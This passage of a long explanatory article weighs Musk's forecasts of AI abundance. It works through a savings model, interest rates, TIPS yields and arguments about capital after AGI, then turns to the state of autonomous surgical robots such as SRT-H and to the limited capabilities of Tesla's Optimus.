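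The model also needs a rule for how much she values money at different levels of wealth. Logarithmic utility is a common choice, and it means that every doubling of her spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. One extra unit of spending is then worth 1 divided by what she already spends, so it is worth ten times as much to her at 30 as at 300. She chooses *s* to make this total as large as possible:

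ln(100 − *s*) + *p* ln(300 + *s*) + (1 − *p*) ln(30 + *s*)

She should keep saving until the last unit costs her as much satisfaction today as she expects it to bring later:

1/(100 − *s*) = *p*/(300 + *s*) + (1 − *p*)/(30 + *s*)

If abundance is impossible, *p* is 0 and the equation reduces to 100 − *s* = 30 + *s*, so she saves 35 and spends 65 in each period. At even odds, the best amount to save is about 17, which leaves her 83 to spend now and either 47 later without abundance or 317 with it. Setting *s* to 0 and multiplying both sides by 300 gives 3 = *p* + 10(1 − *p*), so she should save nothing once *p* reaches 7/9, or about 78%.

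The last column of this table applies the same proportions to someone who would save $500 a month if she ruled out abundance altogether:

| Chance of abundance | Best amount to save | Equivalent per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35 | $500 |
| 10% | 32 | $460 |
| 25% | 28 | $390 |
| 50% | 17 | $250 |
| 75% | 2 | $30 |
| 78% or more | 0 | $0 |

Taking Musk seriously is therefore a reason to save less, but a *p* of 50% only halves the amount. Here *p* is the chance that abundance reaches this woman in time for her retirement, which is lower than the chance that AI becomes very capable. Suppose she accepts Ege Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation, plans to retire that year, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the gains would reach people like her. Then *p* is 30%, and she should save about 26.

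### Which assumptions drive the result

The size of the abundance hardly matters, because an extra unit is worth almost nothing to her once she is rich. If she would receive 3,000 in the good future instead of 300, the probability of that future at which she stops saving would fall from 78% to 71%, and no amount of wealth would bring it below 70%. At even odds, unlimited wealth in the good future would lower her best saving only from 17 to 13.

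Her income in the bad future matters much more. If her pension would be 50, she can stop saving once abundance is 60% likely. If it would be 10, she needs to be 93% sure, and if she would have no income at all, she should always save something. Musk's advice is therefore fairly harmless for a retired civil servant with a generous pension, but a freelancer with no pension has to be almost certain he is right before following it.

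Logarithmic utility also describes someone rather willing to take risks. Economists often assume more caution, for example that the value of an extra unit falls with the square of spending. Under that rule she saves about 24 at even odds and stops saving only at a probability of 92%.

Assuming that savings earn no return also favours Musk. At 5% a year for 20 years, savings grow to 2.65 times their original value, and she should keep saving until abundance is about 99% likely. But the model also leaves out people's preference for having things sooner. If she discounts the future by the same 5% a year, the two effects cancel, and the likelihood at which she should stop saving returns to 78%.

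All these versions assume that she gets the 300 whether or not she owns anything. This assumption supports Musk's advice more than any other does, and his critics in economics mostly reject it.

### Riches, extinction and the interest rate

The case for saving less rests on consumption smoothing, which means that people try to keep their spending steady from year to year. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the economist Basil Halperin explains that people who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save this year. There is also no reason to save for someone who expects to be dead by then and has nobody to leave money to.

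The same model can include the risk of extinction. If there is a 10% chance that nobody survives to retire, and a 50% chance of abundance if people do survive, the best amount to save falls from 17 to 14. With no chance of abundance, the risk of dying before retirement would have to reach 70% before she should save nothing. So a real fear of AI catastrophe justifies saving somewhat less, but few people are pessimistic enough that they should save nothing.

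What a whole country of such people would do to interest rates is the subject of a paper by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. Their starting point is the Ramsey rule, a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *ρ* is impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption per person, and *σ* measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, 1% growth implies a real rate of 2%, and 30% growth implies 31%. Musk's forecast of a tenfold economy in ten years requires 26% growth a year, which would mean a rate of about 27%. A risk of extinction raises *ρ*, since people who may not be alive later care less about the future. A 2% chance of extinction every year would add about two percentage points to the rate.

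If everybody expected to be rich and stopped saving, borrowers would have to offer much higher interest rates to attract money, which would undo much of the case for saving less. At 27% a year, a dollar saved today would grow to almost $11 in ten years. The argument for saving less is therefore most useful to someone who expects to be rich when the rest of the market doesn't expect riches.

Chow and colleagues also describe cases in which expecting growth would not make people save less. People who care only about how they compare with their neighbours gain nothing when everyone gets richer together. New products could also keep money valuable. If AI led to a treatment that added ten healthy years to a life, an extra $50,000 might matter more to a retiree than it does now, even if food and clothes cost almost nothing. Nicholas Decker similarly argues in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative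 AI raise interest rates?* (2025) that better goods make a future dollar worth more, which gives people a reason to save more.

Uncertainty also encourages saving, because extra money matters most in the futures where people are poor. When growth follows a bell-shaped distribution, the Ramsey rule gains another term, −Var/(2*σ*²), where Var is the variance of growth. With *σ* at 1, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points lowers the interest rate by two percentage points. For the same reason, the woman in the two-outcome model still saves when the outcomes are equally likely, although her average retirement income would be 165, well above what she earns now.

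### What bond prices reveal

If investors shared Musk's confidence, real interest rates should be extremely high. Yields on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, measure these rates almost directly. The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The 30-year TIPS auctioned in August yielded 2.973%, the highest for that maturity since October 2001, according to Enna's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026).

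These yields are high for this century, but under the Ramsey rule, with the values above, they correspond to growth of about 2% a year. In the forum post that they later developed into their paper, Chow and colleagues concluded that low long-term rates mean either that transformative AI is decades away or that markets badly underestimate it. Halperin said in March that he trusted the markets to rule out 30% growth in the next five or ten years, and perhaps 20. He admitted that a rise to 5% growth, though astonishing by American standards, would be hard to detect in yields.

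The recent rise in yields also doesn't show that investors are coming round to Musk's view. Robertson (2026), in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links it to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments. Borrowing billions for data centres pushes rates up whether or not anybody expects abundance. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits instead. Long-term Treasury yields barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in the first week of November, but they should have dropped if AI had been holding them up. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in their account of the debate at the Federal Reserve, note that even central bankers disagree about how AI affects the underlying level of rates.

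Bond yields respond to news about AI in the opposite way to what the simple theory predicts. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bonds around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Average yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The pattern does not depend on any one, two or three releases.

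In the simplest model, a fall of this size means that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. It could also mean that each release lowered the probability investors gave to extinction or a world without scarcity by about 0.1 percentage points a year. It would be strange for good news about AI to have either effect, so economists have proposed other explanations.

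In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron argue that faster growth makes government debt safer, because tax revenue rises with the economy while most spending doesn't. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt. Investors would then accept a lower yield because they would be more confident of being repaid.

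Another explanation is that investors expect AI to enrich some people and impoverish others. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year but the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. The extra return on shares over safe bonds widens from 6% to more than 20%. If this is right, low yields are not evidence against an AI boom, and someone who keeps all her savings in safe bonds would miss most of the gains. Andrews and Farboodi cite a consistent result by Björkegren, who finds that yields fall after releases of closed models but rise after releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Open models presumably spread their benefits more widely.

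Investors who expected everyone to be rich within 20 years, as Musk does, would not lend to the US government for 30 years at 3%. It is much harder to tell from yields whether investors expect an AI boom whose gains go mainly to owners.

### Whether capital matters more after AGI

Musk told Moonshots listeners in March that money would stop being relevant. A blogger who writes as L Rudolf L had already argued the reverse in a December 2024 essay. A later version, The Intelligence Curse, calls the claim that money won't matter after AGI "exactly backwards". Today, a company that wants to produce more has to persuade people to work for it, and talented people can refuse or ask for more pay. Once AI can do their jobs, the company buys computing power instead. Money can then buy results that used to depend on people's cooperation, and people who live on wages can no longer sell their labor, which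 was all they had to sell.

Many readers took *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024) as investment advice. L Rudolf L added a note to clarify the main point, which is that society has less reason to look after people when factories and data centres matter more than workers. The distinction matters to a saver because capital in general can become decisive while one family's $50,000 still makes little difference to how the family lives, especially if governments support everybody or nobody's property is safe.

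*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, connects the argument to household wealth. Machines and workers have so far needed each other. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so when rich people accumulate capital, each additional machine earns less and the workers who operate the machines earn more. Robots that need no workers would end this pattern, because their owners could keep adding robots without running short of labor. Capital's share of income would then approach 100%.

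Ownership is already very unequal. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population, and Trammell and Patel don't expect a cheap house to gain much from automation, because it contributes nothing to making computers or robots. That is a sensible warning to anyone who treats a house as an investment, but a retiree who owns her home pays no rent, which protects her if her income collapses.

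They advise anyone who wants a meaningful share of future wealth to accumulate capital as early as possible and take unusual risks with it. They add, "you will probably go bust, but it is your only hope of catching up." This may suit people who want to rise in the wealth ranking, but it would be terrible advice for someone who wants a secure old age. In the two-outcome model, such a gamble would usually leave the saver with only a pension of 30 in the future where she most needs savings.

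Trammell and Ho (2026) warn in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that if people lose their jobs to AGI, ordinary households with little saved during the transition could not support themselves afterwards unless somebody redistributed the gains.

The model can include this possibility by keeping the even odds of an AI boom but assuming that the boom leaves the woman with an income of only 10, because her pension depended on taxes on wages, while her savings grow fivefold. The best amount to save is then about 44. That is more than the 35 she would save if she thought AI would change nothing, and two and a half times the 17 she would save if the boom made everybody rich. Her opinion of the technology is the same in both boom cases, and only her opinion of who will benefit differs.

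If everyone reasoned this way, households would compete to save more than one another. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models this competition by assuming that AI replaces all human work and that households control AI workers in proportion to their wealth when it arrives. One-year interest rates in the model rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. Because all households save more at once, none gains on the others, and all have less to spend in the meantime. The paper does not explain why control of AI workers would depend on wealth, so its result shows how people would behave if they expected such a world, not that such a world is likely.

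The strongest doubts are about how long capital could keep earning such high returns. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies to Trammell and Patel that accumulation alone can wipe out labour's share of income only under an extreme condition: the return on capital must stay above wear and tear plus whatever savers demand for waiting, however much capital already exists. If robots need land and land runs short, the return falls and accumulation slows. Albrecht's condition matters less if machines become so cheap that no employer would pay a person a living wage, because that could happen without endless accumulation. And for someone retiring in 2045, a few decades of high returns would be enough to make saving worthwhile.

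Today's owners also might not keep what they have. *Keeping capital is the challenge* argues that savings would hold their value only while investors can get reliable information. An index fund is a good investment today because millions of people can check accounts, compare companies and sue over fraud. If AI systems made finance too complicated for people to follow, small investors could lose their savings without anyone openly confiscating them.

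Governments could also tax the gains. Trammell and Patel favour a high and progressive tax on capital, and they think democracies would find redistribution easier than today because full automation would remove the need to reward hard work. People would then receive some income even if they had not saved. But capital moves easily between countries, so such a tax would need international agreement. A progressive tax would also take little from somebody with $200,000. The prospect of redistribution weakens the case for racing to get rich, but it is too uncertain to replace a pension.

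### Falling prices and existing savings

Musk expects prices to fall, which would make existing savings buy more. If the tenfold economic growth he forecasts reduced prices by 80%, $100,000 would buy what $500,000 buys today. A retiree who now spends $40,000 a year would need $8,000 to live the same way. Under the common rule of withdrawing 4% a year, she would need savings of $200,000 instead of $1 million.

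Abundance of this kind lets a retiree live comfortably on modest savings. Those savings become irrelevant only if everything she needs is free or somebody guarantees her the income to buy it.

Falling prices even give people a reason to hold more cash. In the version of the model where abundance brings an income of 300, suppose that prices also fall by 80% in that future, so that each unit of savings buys five times as much. At even odds, the best amount to save rises from 17 to 29. A saver who was certain of abundance would still save 20, because her money would gain so much buying power.

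Falling prices would raise the buying power of cash and of ordinary bonds, which pay fixed amounts in dollars. Shares would gain only if companies kept some of the cost savings as profit. If the central bank printed enough money to keep prices from falling, cash would gain nothing. A retiree who spends most of her money on rent in a popular area would also gain much less than average.

### Less drastic changes

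A household can act on Musk's forecast without giving up on saving, for example by saving somewhat less. In the two-outcome model, a person who gives abundance a 25% chance reduces her saving by about a fifth.

A household can also keep more of its savings where it can withdraw them easily. If AI takes jobs before it lowers the cost of living, the hardest years could come in a worker's forties or fifties, when much of her wealth is in accounts that penalize early withdrawals. A larger emergency fund helps, and so does a Roth IRA, a US retirement account from which savers can withdraw their contributions, though not the growth, at any age without tax or penalty.

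Stopping contributions to a workplace plan is less attractive if the employer matches them. Suppose an employer adds 50 cents for every dollar a worker puts into a 401(k). If she later leaves the company and withdraws the $1.50, paying 22% income tax and the 10% early-withdrawal penalty, she keeps $1.02. Had she taken the dollar as pay, she would have kept 78 cents after tax. She comes out ahead even after the penalty, provided she stays long enough for the employer's contribution to become hers. A worker who expects Musk to be right should therefore cut her unmatched contributions first.

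She could also change what she owns. An index fund, like the one Allison Schrager owns, would already give her part of any extra profits from AI. A fund of AI companies would protect her more against losing her job to AI, but that protection is expensive. In the model of *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), investors buy AI shares partly as insurance against a sudden advance that destroys their income from work. If they see a 1% chance of such an advance, AI shares cost roughly twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. The insurance is also incomplete, because the public cannot buy shares in many of the companies that would gain most. Trammell and Patel report that private firms now hold 19% of US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

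How much of this insurance a person needs depends on her job. A translator whose clients already use AI has more reason to want it than a plumber does. A programmer at an AI company who is paid partly in shares has the opposite problem, since she could lose both her job and her savings if AI investment collapsed.

Varghese suggests waiting to cut saving until housing or care costs have fallen and stayed down, or until there is a dependable new income. Musk's universal high income doesn't yet qualify, because nobody can say how much it would pay or when it would start. A nurse from Kerala who works in Dubai and plans to retire in India also doesn't know which country would pay her.

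## What robots can do in surgery

Health care is one of the hardest expenses for retirees to avoid, and Musk used surgery as an example of how robots would make it cheap. Surgeons already use robots in millions of operations a year, but they control the robot's movements in almost all of them. A few robots perform a preset task under supervision, such as milling bone or removing prostate tissue. Robots that can adapt as soft organs move and change shape are still experimental, and researchers have tested them mostly on animals or animal tissue.

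### What an operation demands of a machine

US surgeons remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, usually through a few small openings in the abdomen. The surgeon inflates the abdomen with gas, inserts a camera and long instruments, and operates while watching the camera's picture on a screen. An assistant holds the gallbladder up while the surgeon clears away fat to expose two thin tubes, a duct and an artery. The surgeon clips and cuts both, then peels the gallbladder off the liver.

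The picture on the screen is often poor because the electric instruments that seal blood vessels produce smoke, blood covers the landmarks, and the lens fogs up. The camera also shows only surfaces, so fat may hide the duct.

Soft tissue moves with every breath and changes shape when an instrument pulls on it, so a scan from the day before shows only roughly where it will be during surgery. In gallbladder surgery, the surgeon has to pull hard enough to expose the duct, but too much force can tear an inflamed gallbladder and spill bile. Surgeons judge the force partly by watching how the tissue stretches, and some newer robots can measure it. In September, the manufacturer Intuitive announced European clearance for force feedback on its da Vinci 5 robot, according to *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026).

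The main bile duct runs close to the duct the surgeon has to cut, and in some patients the ducts or arteries take an unusual course. Surgeons injure the main duct in roughly 3 of every 1,000 operations, and repairing it can require major surgery. A robot would have to detect when a patient's anatomy differs from what it was trained on and stop operating.

When a bleed starts suddenly, the surgeon has to quickly press on the vessel, suck away the blood and find the source before placing a clip, because a clip placed blindly might close the bile duct. Sometimes the only safe choice is to open the abdomen.

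### Who controls the robot

Most surgical robots in hospitals are teleoperated, meaning a surgeon at a console controls every movement. The best-known example, the da Vinci, filters out hand tremor and scales down the surgeon's movements, but it doesn't decide where to cut. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million da Vinci operations worldwide in 2025, according to Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*.

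Researchers grade surgical autonomy, meaning how much of an operation a robot plans and carries out without a surgeon's control, from level 0 to level 5. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, applied levels 1 to 5 to the 49 surgical robots that they found in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearances from 2015 to 2023:

| Level | What the robot does | Example | Robots cleared |
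|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Nothing | Ordinary hand-held instruments | Not counted |
| 1: assistance | Follows the surgeon's movements | da Vinci | 42 (86%) |
| 2: task autonomy | Performs a preset task under supervision | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet | 4 (8%) |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Plans for the individual patient and acts once the surgeon approves | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants | 3 (6%) |
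| 4: high autonomy | Performs a whole operation with little human help | None | 0 |
| 5: full autonomy | Operates without any human involvement | None | 0 |

The percentages are shares of robot models, not of operations. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data in their FDA records. Of the other two robots at level 3, one takes prostate biopsies and the other harvests hair follicles for transplants. The hair-transplant robot therefore ranks above the da Vinci, although surgeons use the da Vinci for much harder operations. The scale measures independence, not skill, and Musk predicted that robots would have both.

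Researchers also apply the scale inconsistently. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a January 2026 review, puts most commercial systems at level 0, while *Surgery 4.0* puts bone-milling robots at level 4. A robot's claimed level means little without a description of what the surgeon still did.

### The LASIK comparison

Musk's example of surgical automation was LASIK, in which lasers reshape the front of the eye to correct vision. In The Singju Post's transcript, he asks whether anyone would want an ophthalmologist to do this with a hand-held laser. He is right that patients accept a machine once it is clearly better than a surgeon's hand.

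The eye surgeon still measures the cornea, the clear front layer of the eye, decides whether the patient is suitable, sets the treatment and fixes the eye in position. One laser then cuts a thin flap in the cornea. The surgeon lifts the flap, a second laser removes tissue underneath in a programmed pattern, and the surgeon puts the flap back. *Surgery 4.0* classes the laser steps as level 4 because the machine carries them out while the surgeon only supervises.

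The laser can follow a program because the surgeon can calculate the result in advance. For short-sightedness, a standard approximation gives the depth of tissue to remove at the centre:

depth ≈ *S*² × *D* / 3

Here the depth is in thousandths of a millimetre, *S* is the width of the treated area in millimetres and *D* is the correction in dioptres, the unit on a glasses prescription. A 3-dioptre correction over 6 mm removes 36 thousandths of a millimetre from a cornea about 540 thousandths thick. Each laser pulse removes a known amount.

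No formula of this kind exists for taking out a gallbladder. An abdominal surgeon has to find the target first, and every pull or cut changes its shape. The cornea is exposed, transparent and free of blood vessels. The laser doesn't push on it, and a tracker can correct for small eye movements. Robots that mill bone or aim radiation at a brain tumour also have a target that hardly changes shape, since bone is rigid and the skull holds the brain nearly still.

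LASIK is also weak evidence for a humanoid surgeon. Engineers solved the problem of unsteady hands by using a machine that doesn't need them. An Optimus robot would hold surgical instruments as a human surgeon does, so it would be more like the ophthalmologist Musk mocked than like the laser.

### From bowel stitches to gallbladders

Robots have done some surgical work by themselves for decades. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) dates the start to 1991, when the PROBOT robot cut away prostate tissue. In 2019 a robotic catheter navigated on its own along the walls of a beating animal heart to a leaky valve, according to Harvard Medical School's *A First in Medical Robotics*.

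In the best-known experiment on soft tissue, in 2022, a robot built at Johns Hopkins University sewed the cut ends of the bowel together in four live pigs, which the researchers then observed for a week. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) tracked the tissue with a special camera and fluorescent markers. It proposed plans for the stitches, and a human operator chose one. STAR placed its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons but worked more slowly. ASME's *Robot Performs Laparoscopic Surgery* reports that the robot still needed a way to detect its own errors and redo the work.

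STAR's engineers had programmed its procedure in advance. For SRT-H in 2025, their colleagues at Johns Hopkins and Stanford instead trained a da Vinci robot by imitation learning, in which software learns to reproduce recorded human actions. People operated the robot on gallbladders from dead pigs while the system recorded camera images and arm movements. Annotators labelled each step in words, such as "grab gallbladder", and corrections, such as "move right arm to the right". Some demonstrators made mistakes on purpose and then showed how to recover. The project page, *SRT-H* (2025), gives a total of about 18,000 demonstrations.

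SRT-H consists of two neural networks. Every three seconds, the first uses the latest pictures to produce an instruction in plain English, either the next step or a correction. The second turns that instruction and the current pictures into about two seconds of arm movement. In one recording, the clip applier approached both tubes at once, and a correction redirected it to one. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the first network produced the right next step 97% of the time but the right correction only 70% of the time. A wrong correction doesn't necessarily ruin the operation, because the network can issue a new one three seconds later.

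The system succeeded on all eight gallbladders in the test, completing 17 steps on each without human correction. This is encouraging, but eight successes cannot show that failures are rare. A robot that failed 31% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding on all eight (0.69⁸ = 0.05). Small error rates also add up over a long operation. If each of 17 steps worked 99% of the time and the robot could not recover from errors, it would complete only 84% of operations.

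In a preliminary comparison, SRT-H moved its instruments more smoothly and over shorter distances than an expert surgeon but was nearly 41% slower. The researchers had altered the tools to make the motions without clipping or cutting, which let the robot and the surgeon work on the same tissue. The comparison therefore did not measure which of them would injure patients less often.

The headline of Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) overstates the result, although the text correctly describes a portion of an operation. SRT-H clipped and cut the two tubes. It did not expose them or peel the gallbladder off the liver, and a person changed its tools and loaded the clips. The tissue did not bleed or move with breathing. SRT-H worked well when the researchers added red dye, but dye, unlike bleeding, doesn't keep flowing over the spot where the clip has to go.

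Axel Krieger, who led the SRT-H research, told Medical Design Briefs that tests on live animals would come next and that a surgical robot must work reliably across thousands of cases. He expects autonomy to arrive gradually, as driver assistance did in cars, with surgeons supervising.

### Live animals in 2026

Yee and colleagues reported in September 2026 that a robot trained by imitation had removed the appendix from three of four live rabbits. They clipped sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations, totaling 135 minutes, on four other rabbits. The trained software then controlled two general-purpose robot arms. In the three successful cases, it grasped and lifted the appendix and burned through it without the surgeon touching the instruments. These runs took 34, 17 and 15 seconds. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit stopped one arm before the software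 could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

While the software controlled the robot, the instruments never strayed more than 0.84 mm from their pivot point in the abdominal wall. Every error above 5 mm that day happened while a person was steering the arms.

But the surgeon had placed the instruments and pressed a key to tell the software which phase of the operation it was in. The program meant to recognize the phase from the video matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time, though a person could easily tell whether the appendix had been lifted. An inflamed human appendix stuck to the bowel would be far harder to remove than these.

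Yee and colleagues also found that better imitation can make a robot more dangerous. In simulations, they let more of the image-processing network adapt to the surgical recordings. The average error in copying the surgeon fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs in which an instrument strayed over 10 mm from its pivot point rose from 6% to 69%, so a developer who looked only at copying error would have picked one of the least safe versions.

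In the 2026 experiment closest to Musk's picture of a humanoid surgeon, the robot had no autonomy. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) reports gallbladder removals in two live pigs, with a senior surgeon controlling a Unitree G1 humanoid. The surgeon's time at the controls fell from 56 minutes in the first operation to 32 in the second, and the number of times the team had to recalibrate or reposition the robot fell from eight to four. People clipped the duct and artery with conventional instruments because no suitable clip applier fitted the robot. The second pig had minor bleeding and a small bile leak, which the team controlled.

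In bench tests, the humanoid followed a straight line to within 1.3 mm but strayed by about 10 mm from a circle of 40 mm radius. Dedicated surgical robots are accurate to about 1 mm. In a standard exercise of moving pegs, 13 surgeons took an average of 118 seconds with a da Vinci surgical robot, 560 with the humanoid and 878 with jointed hand-held tools. The times with hand-held tools seem oddly long, since the exercise normally has a limit of 300 seconds and even the senior surgeons averaged 450. The surgeons may not have been used to those tools, which would make the humanoid look better than it is.

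Other teams are automating narrower jobs. In *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026), a robot kept the camera pointed at the instruments in a live pig while surgeons worked by hand. Automated tumour removal is less advanced. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* reports only three earlier studies in which a robot removed a complete tumour mass, and none solved the problem of tracking tissue as it bends, comes apart and disappears from view.

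*Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a January 2026 review, found no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI in patients. Nordqvist reported in September that surgeons still controlled operations in hospitals.

### Sharing the experience of every operation

On the podcast, Diamandis argued that robots would overtake surgeons by pooling what they learn. He said the first thing to ask a surgeon is how often he or she has done the operation, and that with a shared memory, every Optimus robot would have seen "every possible perturbation of everything". He added that a robot can see infrared light and doesn't arrive at work after a quarrel at home.

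Pooling recordings would help most with rare problems. At 3 bile duct injuries per 1,000 operations, a surgeon who removes 100 gallbladders a year for 30 years would see about nine. Recordings of all 700,000 gallbladder removals in the US each year would contain about 2,100. Once one robot had learned to avoid the injury, the company could copy its software to all the others overnight.

Most of those recordings are not in a form that robots can easily learn from. A teleoperated robot records how the instruments move, but hand-held surgery leaves only video. Yee and colleagues cite a US sample from 2012 to 2019 in which 76% of minimally invasive abdominal operations were hand-held. Software can estimate the movements from video, but its errors were typically 6 to 12 mm in earlier robot-training studies. In the rabbit project, a depth error of 2.7 mm was enough to spoil the lifting step.

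Manufacturers and hospitals hold most of the recordings from commercial robots. *ImitateCholec*, one of the larger public collections, contains about 20 hours of work on 34 gallbladders from dead pigs. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes public recordings of 99 human gallbladder operations on CMR Surgical's Versius robot. Surgeons performed about 32,000 times as many operations with da Vinci robots in 2025. Tesla sells no surgical robot, so it would have to buy such data or collect its own. A useful collection would also have to link each movement to how the patient fared weeks later, because a stitch that looks neat can still leak.

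Skills don't transfer easily either. Yee and colleagues found that training first on dead rabbits helped only when recordings from live animals were scarce. With half or more of the live recordings, it made almost no difference. They also tried GR00T-H, a general model for medical robots that its developers released with a large shared dataset. After extra training on the rabbit task, none of its 24 saved versions closed an instrument on the tissue in simulation, whereas the team's own specialized model completed the approach in 81% of runs. The comparison covered only one task, with 16 runs per model, and another team might have got better results from GR00T-H. Still, it gives little support to the idea that a robot can draw on everybody's experience.

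Both problems may become smaller. The sensors in the rabbit study fit ordinary instruments and run for about 20 hours on a charge, so hospitals could start recording movements that they don't capture now. The robot in that study also needed only 135 minutes of demonstrations, though its task was much shorter than SRT-H's. Robots could also practice in simulation, as AI has done with games, but simulated soft tissue still doesn't reliably behave like real tissue.

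A faulty update to shared software could also affect every robot on the same day, whereas a surgeon's bad habit harms only that surgeon's patients. And the robots' shared memory would not include complications that nobody recorded.

### What "better than the best surgeon" would mean

Musk did not say what Optimus would be better at. Speed, smoothness and accuracy are easy to measure, and SRT-H has already moved more smoothly than an expert. Patients care more about whether they survive, recover without complications and avoid a second operation. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, an August 2026 review, concludes that no single measure is enough and recommends a scorecard that includes safety and clinical results.

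It is also hard to identify the best surgeon. Suppose 1,000 surgeons have the same 1% risk of a serious complication and each performs 100 operations. About 366 of them would have no serious complications by luck alone (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366). Outstanding surgeons may have higher complication rates than average ones because other doctors send them the hardest cases. A fair test would therefore compare the robot with a panel of highly rated specialists instead of a single surgeon.

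The researchers would assign patients at random to the robot or to a surgeon from the panel, including patients with severe inflammation or unusual anatomy. Assessors who didn't know who had operated would count complications over the following months. The number of patients needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two complication rates. The factor 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the surgeons had serious complications in 2% of operations and the robot in 1%, each group would need about 2,300 patients. To show that the robot had halved bile duct injuries from 0.3% to 0.15%, each would need about 15,600. Eight pig gallbladders and four rabbits are a long way from either number.

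Such a trial would cover only one operation, while Musk's claim was about surgeons in general. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan told The Independent that robots were unlikely to outperform people in every branch of surgery within three years, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Predicts Robots Will Be Better Surgeons Than Humans* (2026). A robot could be better than any surgeon at knee implants and still be unable to treat injuries from a car crash. Surgeons also decide whether to operate, and a trial limited to patients already booked for surgery would not test that skill.

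The trial would also have to count every operation in which a surgeon stepped in to fix a problem as a failure of the robot. Otherwise the surgeon's help would make the robot's results look better than they were. A robot that beat the specialists only with a surgeon standing by could still be worth having, but it would do little about the shortage of surgeons that Musk wants it to solve.

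## Tesla's Optimus robot and the three-year deadline

Musk expects the robot surgeon to be Optimus, which Tesla began building on a high-volume line in Fremont, California, in October 2026. Tesla does not appear to have shown the robot operating on anything, even a plastic model, or to have announced a medical programme. By Musk's forecast on the podcast, robot surgeons should outnumber human ones by December 2028. The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla’s self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty* reports that he made a similar claim two months before the podcast, telling investors on the October 2025 earnings call that robots could improve health care by working as the world's most advanced surgeons.

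### The robot in late 2026

The Fremont line builds Optimus 3, which weighs about 70 kg, walks on two legs and relies mainly on cameras. Tesla wants its hands to match the human hand, which has about 27 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. The 2023 hand had 11, with touch sensors in every finger, and the one Tesla showed in late 2024 had 22. Extra joints let a hand take more positions, but they don't guarantee that it moves gently, accurately or reliably.

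Optimus has done little work so far. In October 2025, according to GMT8 Press, Tesla said the robot was guiding visitors around the clock at its engineering headquarters in Palo Alto. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, reports that Musk admitted in January 2026 that none of the robots were doing useful work. The first robots from Fremont won't change that immediately, because Tesla planned to use them to collect training data, according to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). Owens (2026) reports in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that outside customers will come later, starting with industrial users.

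People have controlled Optimus in some of its best-known appearances. When Musk posted a video of it folding a shirt in January 2024, he added that it could not yet do this autonomously. At a Tesla event that October, robots served drinks and chatted with guests while employees remotely controlled much of what they did.

On Tesla's second-quarter 2026 earnings call (Tesla, 2026), Musk said that the impressive humanoid robots on the internet were all pre-programmed or remote-controlled. He said that no humanoid robot could yet do general tasks and that Optimus would be the first, which implies that Optimus could not do them last summer. In October he promised to release, within a month or two, a video of Optimus doing things that nobody had programmed in advance. The video would be better evidence if it also showed the failed attempts.

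### Practice in the Optimus Academy

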